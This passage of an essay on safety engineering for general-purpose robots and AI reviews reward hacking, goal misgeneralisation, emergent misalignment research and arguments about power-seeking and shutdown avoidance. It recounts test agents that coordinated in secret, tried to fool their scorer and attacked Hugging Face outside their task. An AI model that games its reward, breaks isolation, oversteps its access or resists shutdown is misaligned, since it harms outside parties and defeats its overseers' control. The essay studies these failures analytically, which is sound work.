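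Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, doubts that limits added afterwards can make an overly general system safe. He applies what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions and patching the resulting problems until the main constraint is what people can understand. The most serious problems arise when nobody knows what the software should or should not do.

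Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. Even its developers understand little of how a large model works, and other companies build products on top of it, which further separates the programmers from the people who know the job. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For many safety-critical uses, he recommends simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse.

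Part of Dobbe's case is familiar from industrial robots. He treats safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings, including the people who operate it, so a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, like a robot arm with no tool or job. For example, a wrong weather forecast doesn't necessarily endanger an aircraft, because pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Even a perfectly accurate face-recognition system can do great harm if its owner uses it to persecute people.

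This supports a weaker conclusion than the word "oxymoron" suggests. A general model can't be called safe everywhere, but it might still be safe in a particular factory. Dobbe's own answer to whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe is "in some ways, yes". He prefers simpler models, which may be easier to analyse, but a simple controller in a home won't account for hazards such as blankets catching fire.

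### One assessment for each use

Khlaaf's remedy works well when a buyer uses a general machine for one job. The humanoids that sort metal brackets for Mercedes-Benz run on a general model, but engineers can assess the bins, trays and people around them much as they would for the packing arm. The model's ability to water plants doesn't affect that assessment if nobody at the factory asks it to do so.

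A household robot is harder to assess in this way because people buy it to do many different tasks. Suppose engineers assessed 200 household tasks separately and found each one safe. The robot could still clean a sink with bleach and then wipe the same surface with ammonia. Two hundred tasks make 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs, and an engineer checking one pair per working day would need about 160 years. Most pairs would be irrelevant, and engineers could handle many of the others in groups, for instance by forbidding any two cleaning products on one surface. But they would have to think of each group first, and some hazards involve three tasks or an unexpected guest.

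One alternative is to assess each command when someone gives it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which has a language model look for foreseeable hazards before the robot receives a plan. The model examines the task, the surroundings and the user, checking each for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. SafeGate's developers adapted these four types from ISO 12100 and ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots.

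Like the engineers' procedure, SafeGate puts a hazard analysis before any movement, but an AI model does the analysis within moments. This is a modest version of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted, since the system works out the consequences of its own actions. But if the language model lacks the information that two chemicals react, the hazard won't appear in any of the 12 combinations. Sinha and colleagues expect that automatic safeguards for general robots may need to understand as broad a range of situations as the robots do.

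A human-level machine may be better compared to a person. A surgeon has general intelligence, but a hospital only needs to check the surgeon's competence at surgery, not safety at every conceivable job. Flying a plane requires a separate licence. A human-level machine could similarly be allowed to keep accounts but not to trade shares, which would make Khlaaf's separate assessments practical for quite broad jobs. But licensing doesn't physically stop a surgeon from flying a plane. It depends on the surgeon's willingness to obey and on other people's ability to prevent or punish violations. Similarly, a limit on a machine's permissions restricts what it does only if the machine complies with it or something else enforces it.

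### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked an outside company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

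The agents were programs without bodies. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on exercises in exploiting software weaknesses, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

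The agents seem to have wanted a passing score. Each had instructions to exploit its target through one particular weakness, with a warning that any other approach would fail. The exercise developers estimate that this was impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer, which is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had used the permitted method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included that check, so the agents could have passed by cheating without attacking anyone.

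The agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. They reasoned that it would help the group's research on cheating, and METR also found that they were generally inclined to help other agents.

The packing arm stays within its task because its program contains no other task, and the bolts and fence hold even if the program fails. For OpenAI's agents, the limit was a sentence in their instructions, which they understood and disregarded. A hazard list that covered only what the agents were supposed to do would have left out the attack. The difference is one of kind for the common shortcut of describing a machine's task and assuming the machine will do nothing else, because that assumption holds for the arm but failed for the agents.

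The conditions were unusual, however. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the agents' hacking ability. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Some agents may have mistaken messages from other agents for legitimate instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to cooperate in certain cases. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and warned that these agents made mistakes. The incident is good evidence that capable agents can ignore a task boundary on a large scale, but it does not show how often they would do so in ordinary work.

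The danger was partly foreseeable. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. An engineer who knew this could have listed "agents communicate and act outside the test" as a hazard in June, without guessing that the victim would be Hugging Face. Listing it would have given OpenAI a reason to set tighter limits on what the agents could reach. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and has since said that it is building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access.

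An experiment in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) supports limiting access. It tested five AI models on work in six fields, varying the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the rules and whether an unsafe action was available. Each combination was run five times, for 1,200 runs in total. In the 600 runs where no unsafe action was available, no agent crossed its boundary, even under high pressure and with weakened rules. This is almost true by definition, since an agent can hardly take an action that isn't available. In practice, the difficulty is knowing which actions are available. OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents, but they found an opening it had missed.

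Engineers can therefore keep the first two steps of their procedure for a general machine if they define its limits by what it can reach as well as what they want it to do. They would list hazards for each account, door, tool and person it can reach. This is much more work than for the packing arm, but the same method works as long as they can find the openings before the machine does. A human-level machine would be about as good at finding them as the engineers are, and its owners could run many copies of it. The owners would also have to give it wide access to benefit from it. To keep a firm's accounts and pay its bills, for example, it would need to see the accounts and be able to move money.

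## Specifying what the machine should do

The packing arm's specification gives the point above the conveyor where the gripper closes, the speed of the swing, a place on the pallet for each box, and the space above the aisle that the arm must not enter. If boxes land 10 cm too far to the left, an engineer corrects the coordinate. The arm's program never searches for a better way to stack boxes, so it cannot find one that satisfies the instructions but defeats their purpose.

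Most household jobs are hard to specify like this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to define success using a robot's sensor readings. Developers often let the machine learn such jobs instead. In reinforcement learning, they define a reward, a number that should be high when the machine does well. A training program then adjusts the machine's behaviour over many attempts to raise that number.

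### Rewards from human judgment

Christiano and colleagues avoided writing the reward by hand. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices by giving every clip a score. The predicted probability that a person would prefer clip A to clip B was:

*exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))*

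If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the network predicts an 88 percent chance that people will choose A. When they choose B instead, training raises B's score relative to A's. Meanwhile, the robot practises to earn high scores. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 of these judgments, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

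Another simulated robot in the project had to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people who judged the clips. This movement earned high scores, so training made it more frequent, and the robot didn't need any intention to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

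### Reward hacking

The simulated robot was reward hacking, like the OpenAI agents that tried to fool their automatic scorer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, it can shut its eyes. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, because cleaning normally uses bleach, it can pour bleach down the drain. If it earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes.

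Suppose the robot earns one point per spill, each clean-up takes 5 minutes, and people spill 10 drinks during an eight-hour day. A robot that cleans up only those spills works for 50 minutes and earns 10 points. But it could spend the other 430 minutes tipping over cups, at a minute each, and cleaning up the spills. Each round would take 6 minutes and earn another point, so the robot could fit in 71 rounds and finish the day with 81 points.

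The developers could subtract a point for every spill the robot causes. That would remove its incentive to make spills if they always knew who had caused them. If they caught only half of the robot's spills, each one it caused and cleaned up would still earn it half a point on average, so they would need a penalty of more than 2 points. They could also cap the reward at 10 points a day, a partial remedy that Amodei and colleagues suggest. On a day with 6 spills, though, the robot would still gain by causing 4 more. Or they could reward a clean floor at the end of the day, however it got clean. The robot would then have no reason to spill coffee, but if its own camera measured the dirt, it could earn the full reward by covering the lens.

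Amodei and colleagues argue that such faults have general causes and are not just mistakes by individual designers. For example, a robot can check its work only through imperfect sensors, and a measure that normally tracks success may stop doing so once a machine is trained intensively to raise it. They accept that developers can often correct these faults in fairly simple systems without much harm, but they expect more trouble as machines and their rewards become more complicated.

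### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

Reward hacking also affects physical robots with narrow jobs. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned reward model called Robometer to score camera images of each attempt. In simulation, the arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which it failed and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. As a control, the researchers trained the same arm using the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. Success then rose by 13.9 points, with little change in wrong-drawer failures.

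They repeated the test on a real arm, with 120 trials for each version:

| Training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened another drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected Robometer score | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer was fairly good at telling successes from failures overall, because most failures achieved little and scored low. But opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well above the average attempt, so training made both this error and successes more common. A developer who checked only the reward model's overall accuracy and the rising success rate would have missed the problem.

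Luo and colleagues corrected the score by redrawing the images with every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looked like progress. They had traced the fault to its cause and removed it, as an engineer would with the packing arm. The arm had only one task, so reward hacking does not require general intelligence. But capability can make it worse. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more effectively.

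### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A machine can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The agent had always been rewarded for reaching the coin, but running to the right had worked just as well in training and was apparently easier to learn.

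The CoinRun agent's failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Its reward is correct, because its score falls when it runs past the coin, so its developers have to change the situations it trains in. They would have to change the reward if the agent were like the cleaning robot, whose score rises when it spills coffee. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But developers have to think of moving the coin, and a household has many more things that could move.

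Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar fault in Gopher, a large language model. They showed it ten worked examples with expressions such as *x + y − 3*, in which the model first asked for the values of the two unknowns. When they gave it *6 + 2*, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The paper distinguishes such cases from ordinary incompetence. A robot that moves competently towards the wrong goal can do a lot of damage, while one that gets stuck in a corner usually does little.

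General-purpose robots may seem to follow an instruction when they have only learned to respond to the scene. In an experiment reported in *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6 percent of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for a version trained with instructions. The scene usually revealed the task, so success was poor evidence that the robot had understood the instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues likewise warn in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) that success alone cannot show whether a robot follows its instructions. A robot with this fault might clear the table whenever it sees dirty plates, even if its owner has asked for more food.

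### Narrow training with broad effects

The drawer robot's fault affected only which object it moved. In a general language model, training on one kind of bad behaviour can affect conversations about almost anything. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

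Betley's team did not find this effect after training on secure code, so additional training alone could not explain it. They also did not find it after training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, which suggests that the apparent reason for writing the code mattered. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected after seeing interesting results, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate because the team could not choose those questions for their striking answers.

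Anthropic found in November 2025 that learning to reward hack could similarly lead to other harmful behavior. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with flawed scoring. Models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, although the training tasks involved only code.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour into a single score, where higher is worse. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five training runs. Misbehaviour rose as models began to cheat, but not in models that never learned to. Models trained on a version of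 the tasks without the loopholes also behaved better, so closing loopholes is one fix that works if developers can find them.

### Replications and fixes

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that exercise. Anthropic found this the most reliable of the methods it tried. In Jose and Stastny's replication, models trained this way still cheated on the coding problems, but they scored very similarly on misalignment to models that had never learned to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly all the time during training with a related prompt and almost stopped when researchers removed it.

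Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same lesson beforehand, by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view when questioned and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, worse than without the documents. The model's stated beliefs were therefore a poor guide to what it would learn next. Inoculation prompting isn't certain to work either, since another 2026 replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

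Some fixes hide misbehaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on standard questions, but 22.3 percent of the time when a prompt asked it to format its answers like code. They also trained a model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with harmless recipes for other dishes. It behaved well when the prompt described someone bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Inoculation prompting also left some misbehaviour that returned when a prompt resembled the one used in training.

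Schreiber and Goldstein had more success by ending training earlier. The effect usually emerged after a model had learned most of the coding task. In 5 of the 7 training runs with the effect, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90 percent of the task performance. It appeared consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models they tested, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

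Other replications differ on which models are vulnerable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability. On their scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour), a model with 14 billion parameters averaged 0.565, while the two newest models averaged 0.079 and 0.001. The largest model they tested had only 70 billion parameters, so these results don't rule out the size effect that Schreiber and Goldstein observed. The lowest score may also be poor evidence about newer models in general, because the training method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

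Other evidence suggests that the effect is fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it and at first seemed able to reverse it with just 40 good examples. The rapid recovery largely disappeared when they made the good and bad answers similar in length. Learning to cheat also does not always lead to broad misalignment. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) trained a model on demonstrations of reward hacking and raised its hacking score from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100, but broad misalignment stayed between 0.8 and 1.4 percent, compared with 0.45 percent for the original model.

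The evidence closest to robots comes from Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They trained a small model that handles images and text on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. Many robot controllers are built on this type of model. Its misalignment score on unrelated pictures rose from about 1 to 71 out of 100, and it still reached 39 when only 10 percent of the training examples were harmful. These scores count the worst of three answers to each question, so they overstate typical behaviour. The model also didn't control a robot, so the study doesn't show that racist answers about photographs would turn into dangerous movements, but a robot's developers would have reason to check.

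### An old problem or a new one?

Emergent misalignment can be understood as goal misgeneralisation on a larger scale. The insecure code examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", much as the CoinRun levels fitted both "get the coin" and "run to the right". A model can learn the broader goal because nothing in its training rules it out. Inoculation prompting works somewhat like moving the coin, because it gives the model an explanation for its behaviour that does not apply elsewhere. On this view, developers face a familiar problem in a machine that can behave in many more ways, and better rewards, more varied training and earlier stopping should all help.

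The alternative is that training changes something like the model's character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes the effect to a persona the model already had before the additional training. Betley's educational control fits this idea well, because writing insecure code for a student suggests a helpful assistant, while slipping it to an unsuspecting user suggests a malicious one. The drawer robot has no comparable persona that could make it rough with cups after it learns to open the wrong drawer.

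The word "character" may imply that these models are more unified than they are. The model trained on fish recipes behaved differently on a fishing trip than on a road trip. Domingues and colleagues also found that training runs with the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in the kinds of misalignment they produced, especially in how much the models deceived or discriminated against people. A single malicious persona would not easily explain these differences.

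Under either explanation, engineers who retrain a general model for one job cannot assume that its behaviour in other jobs is unchanged, whereas after correcting one of the packing arm's coordinates they can recheck just the affected movements. For any method that relies on faults staying local, this is a difference in kind, while writing a good reward gets harder by degrees as a machine's work becomes more varied. The retraining problem already affects some of today's models, so it does not depend on human-level intelligence, and it matters less if developers stop changing a model once they have assessed it.

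A human-level machine would understand that someone who asks for a clean office doesn't want extra coffee on the floor. This should prevent many simple misunderstandings. But developers would still have to make the machine act on what it understood. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were acting outside their task and carried on.

### Doing what people intend, safely

Even a perfect specification would leave safety work to do. Khlaaf regards alignment as one requirement on a system, and distinguishes such requirements from safety requirements, which limit the harm the system may do while meeting them. For instance, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn, but it could cause a crash on the way. A safety requirement therefore forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more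 than 2 m/s².

Khlaaf goes further and argues that alignment should not count as part of safety. That separation is too sharp for a machine that learns, because a bad reward can lead it to cause harm, such as by spilling hot coffee to earn points. But Khlaaf does count harm from failed attempts to meet the intent as a safety concern, so a flawed reward can go on the hazard list like any other fault.

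## Whether a generally intelligent machine would seek power

The packing arm will never try to get past its fence, because its program contains no goal that the fence could block. Some researchers argue that a capable planning machine would have a reason to get past its safeguards, almost regardless of the job its makers gave it. Their argument concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach other goals, as most people pursue money. If the argument is right, engineers can't make such a machine safe just by giving it a harmless job, because more money, more computers and a guarantee that nobody will switch it off would help even a machine that books flights.

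### The argument, premise by premise

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), it would also benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. It might also copy itself, so that losing one copy would matter less.

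The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He lists five things that would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals (goals it pursues for their own sake): survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. His second claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. He uses these two claims to sketch an argument that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, would by default cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

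The argument needs several premises, and a machine can meet some without meeting the rest.

| Premise | Packing arm | General-purpose robot | Human-level machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chooses actions by predicting their results | No | Partly, for tasks of a few minutes | Yes |
| Its predictions cover its own off switch, money and other resources | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Its intelligence does not guarantee a good goal | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
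| More resources or time would help it to reach its goal | No | For some tasks | For many goals |
| Those gains are worth the cost and risk of getting them | No | Rarely | Depends on the goal and the opportunity |
| Its goal does not rule out harmful ways of getting them | No goal to consider | Depends on the instructions | Depends on its training |

The packing arm repeats programmed movements, and nothing in its program links an open gate to fewer stacked boxes. Giving it a faster computer or a bank account would not change what it does.

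The chess computer Deep Blue chose its moves by predicting their results, but it predicted only chess positions, so its predictions could not include being unplugged. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that a chess program has no information about the rest of the world, or even about its own workings. Omohundro's robot would therefore have to be a very different machine, with a model of electricity, money and people as well as chess.

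A general-purpose robot comes closer, because the model that plans its steps may have learned from text that robots have off switches. But that knowledge is of little use if the robot's task is to put a watering can in a bin.

### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of the argument a mathematical form. Suppose a robot can shut down for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in the kitchen, the workshop or the garden. Its goal assigns a value to each of these four end states, but nobody knows the values. If each value is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, each end state has a 1/4 chance of being the best. The probability that the robot must stay on to reach the best one is:

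*1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4*

Staying on leads to three of the four end states, so it is the better choice for most goals, even for a robot with no survival instinct. If staying on led to 99 end states and shutting down still led to one, the probability that staying on is the better choice would be 99 percent.

The theorem doesn't depend on random draws. Any four values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and only 6 of those give the 10 to shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, at least half of such rearrangements favour the branch with more options, by matching each arrangement that favours the smaller branch with a different one that favours the larger. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) increased the figure to at least three quarters for a small world like the robot's. It also raised the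 possibility that only one goal in a million would make it best for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues define power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged across many goals. Even an ideal agent does not always seek more power. In one of their examples, one road leads to three end states and a shorter road leads to two of those three. The longer road gives the agent more power, but it is the better choice only when the best end state is the one the shorter road doesn't reach, which is the case for a third of goals.

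The theorem covers agents that behave optimally in a world with a finite number of states, where what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The world must also have a certain symmetry, so that the larger branch contains something like a copy of the smaller one. The result about shutdown also requires the agent to care about its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely behave optimally and that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent. They expect their main conclusions to still hold, but they say they have not proved that a superintelligent machine would seek power. They also have no formal account of when an agent that gains power takes it from others.

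Trained systems may also differ from the theorem's agents in their goals. Developers choose rewards deliberately, so they can choose one of the minority that favour shutdown, such as a reward for putting away the watering can and then shutting down. A trained agent also may not pursue its reward, like the CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right and ignored the coin.

The example also treats every end state as something the robot might value separately, but many ordinary goals concern only the house. The goal of cleaning the kitchen once gives the robot no reason to stay on after the kitchen is clean, while the goal of keeping it clean does, because someone will eventually spill something.

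### Gallow's objection

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much of their time and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

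Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and works out which choices those desires would favour. In a one-off choice between two actions, neither is more likely to be the better one. Over a series of choices, the agent would tend to keep its desires and to choose actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose it sees one prize a day for five days and can take only one. The first prize has a 1/5 chance of being the one it values most, so it waits with probability 4/5. This resembles Turner's reasoning, but Gallow shows that keeping options open is different from staying alive. If the safe option ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette gives the agent another choice, the same tendency can favour playing the round.

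Gallow also finds a mild bias towards actions that leave less to chance, but no general bias towards survival, resources or better thinking. He concludes that these results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all. The one-off choices are a poor test of the argument, because people usually gather resources to prepare for later decisions. Longer sequences of choices are more relevant. The tendency to keep the same desires matters most for engineers because, as Gallow acknowledges, an agent with that tendency may not let people shut it down to change what it wants. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that agents would have this tendency, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

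Other philosophers have found the general argument weaker than its supporters claim. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that it needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in it but doubts that it predicts much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing what the agent wants. For example, a laboratory gives more power than a newspaper to an agent that wants to cure a disease, but less to one that wants to win an election. Tarsney considers the argument more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A single machine with the abilities of a competent adult would rarely have that chance, although thousands of cooperating copies might.

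Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines both the informal argument and Turner's theorem, and concludes that neither is strong enough to show an existential risk. But a machine that doesn't threaten humanity can still be unsafe, so an engineer needs to know whether the controller could ever have a reason to defeat a safeguard. The packing arm's program could never have such a reason, while a planning machine could have one whenever a safeguard kept it from finishing a job. Gallow's milk example suggests that this reason would often be too weak to act on, because getting around the safeguard would take time or might fail.

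### Do machines need volition?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle think the argument wrongly attributes a will to machines. Brooks expects AI to remain a tool because he believes "sentient volitional intelligence" is enormously harder to build than the systems that impress people today. Searle argues that a machine without consciousness has no real motives, so it could not set out on its own to destroy anyone.

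The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. MIRI wrote that Bostrom's scenario requires only a machine that is good at predicting events and ranking plans by their results, not one that wakes up and starts to hate people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likewise wrote in reply to Brooks and others that the main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not consciousness.

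This reply succeeds against Searle. A chess program may not want to win in any sense that Searle would accept, but it still wins. A machine without real motives would do the same harm as one with them if it produced the same plans. Brooks also predicted that people would be spectacularly lucky to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. By 2026, hundreds of AI agents had joined in an attack on Hugging Face, whether or not they had intentions in Brooks's sense.

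In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell discusses another objection from Brooks, who considers it impossible for a program to be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that the program might understand this, but the problems would not count against its plan if its goal did not take them into account. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved somewhat like this when they knowingly went outside their task.

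Russell goes too far in claiming that self-preservation and resource acquisition would arise as subgoals of any objective. In Gallow's example, a machine fetching milk has no use for extra resources. Russell's claim fits objectives that take a long time or have no natural end.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. But they argue that a machine could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, which includes the ability to reconsider a goal. An adult playing chess with a small child, for instance, may decide that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning. If a machine can reconsider its goals, Müller and Cannon see no reason to assume that every goal could survive being reconsidered.

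Müller and Cannon consider a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider it arbitrary to assume that the machine could reason in the first way but not the second.

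Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider another goal without adopting it. To compare two goals, it needs a standard, and its present goal provides one. A paperclip-making machine considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would usually keep the goal it had. It might switch in unusual cases, such as when a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it adopted the new goal, and promised it many more paperclips if it did.

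Dung argues similarly in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that being able to reconsider a goal does not give a machine a motive to change it. Some people might write excellent papers on ethics without feeling any urge to behave well, and a machine could be like them.

Häggström admits that this defence could fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that anyone who knew them would have to act on them. Dung doubts that even this would prevent harm. A machine could still say that killing is wrong while killing people, and philosophers who hold that sincere moral judgements always motivate could simply say that the machine's judgement was not sincere.

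Häggström and Dung show that a machine could reason well and keep a bad goal. They do less to show that a trained machine would have a single, stable final goal, and Häggström concedes that the defence assumes such goals are possible. Dung finds some support in reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward, but leaves open whether this would hold for all the abilities a superintelligence would need. Today's language models only loosely fit the idea of a machine with one stable goal, since a model that behaves well on a road trip and badly on a fishing trip does not seem to be pursuing the same goal in both.

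### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a way to get the benefits of general intelligence without a single general agent. In this approach, which he called comprehensive AI services, many systems would each do a bounded task, and some would develop new services as people needed them. To build a bridge, for example, one service could draft the design, another could calculate the loads and a third could estimate the cost, while people decided whether to go ahead. Together, the services might be able to do anything a human-level machine could. But each would finish when it delivered its result, so it would have little to gain from acquiring resources or continuing to run afterwards.

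Drexler claimed only that people could do without dangerous agents, not that such agents were impossible. The services he described are closer to tools, which return a result for a person to use. An agent itself acts on the world, observes what happens and continues until it reaches its goal.

The economic objection is that agents would win customers anyway. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would be more useful because they can act without waiting for a person, and would learn better because they can choose what to investigate. Suppose a tool prepares 200 payments a day and an employee needs two minutes to approve each one. The approvals take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is most of the employee's day. A rival firm that lets an agent make the payments saves most of a salary, but no longer has a person reviewing each payment.

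The market in 2026 partly supports both sides. Task-specific machines still dominate factories, and even the Mercedes-Benz robots that run general models only sort brackets. Developers give up accuracy for breadth, which gives buyers a reason to prefer something like Drexler's services. But in software, companies increasingly sell general models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, much as Branwen expected.

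This combination of general models and bounded tasks is less safe than the separate services Drexler proposed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each had a bounded task, but they still sought information, help from other agents and access to outside computers. A bounded task defines when the agent has succeeded, but it doesn't limit how the agent gets there. A service that could only calculate the loads on a bridge could not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever its task was. Drexler's proposal therefore protects people better if each service has narrow abilities or access as well as a bounded task.

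The agents' aims were also much smaller than the argument about power might suggest. They pursued an instrumental goal, finding out how their scorer worked, but this is weak evidence that they would seek lasting control over people.

### Human-level intelligence or open-ended agency

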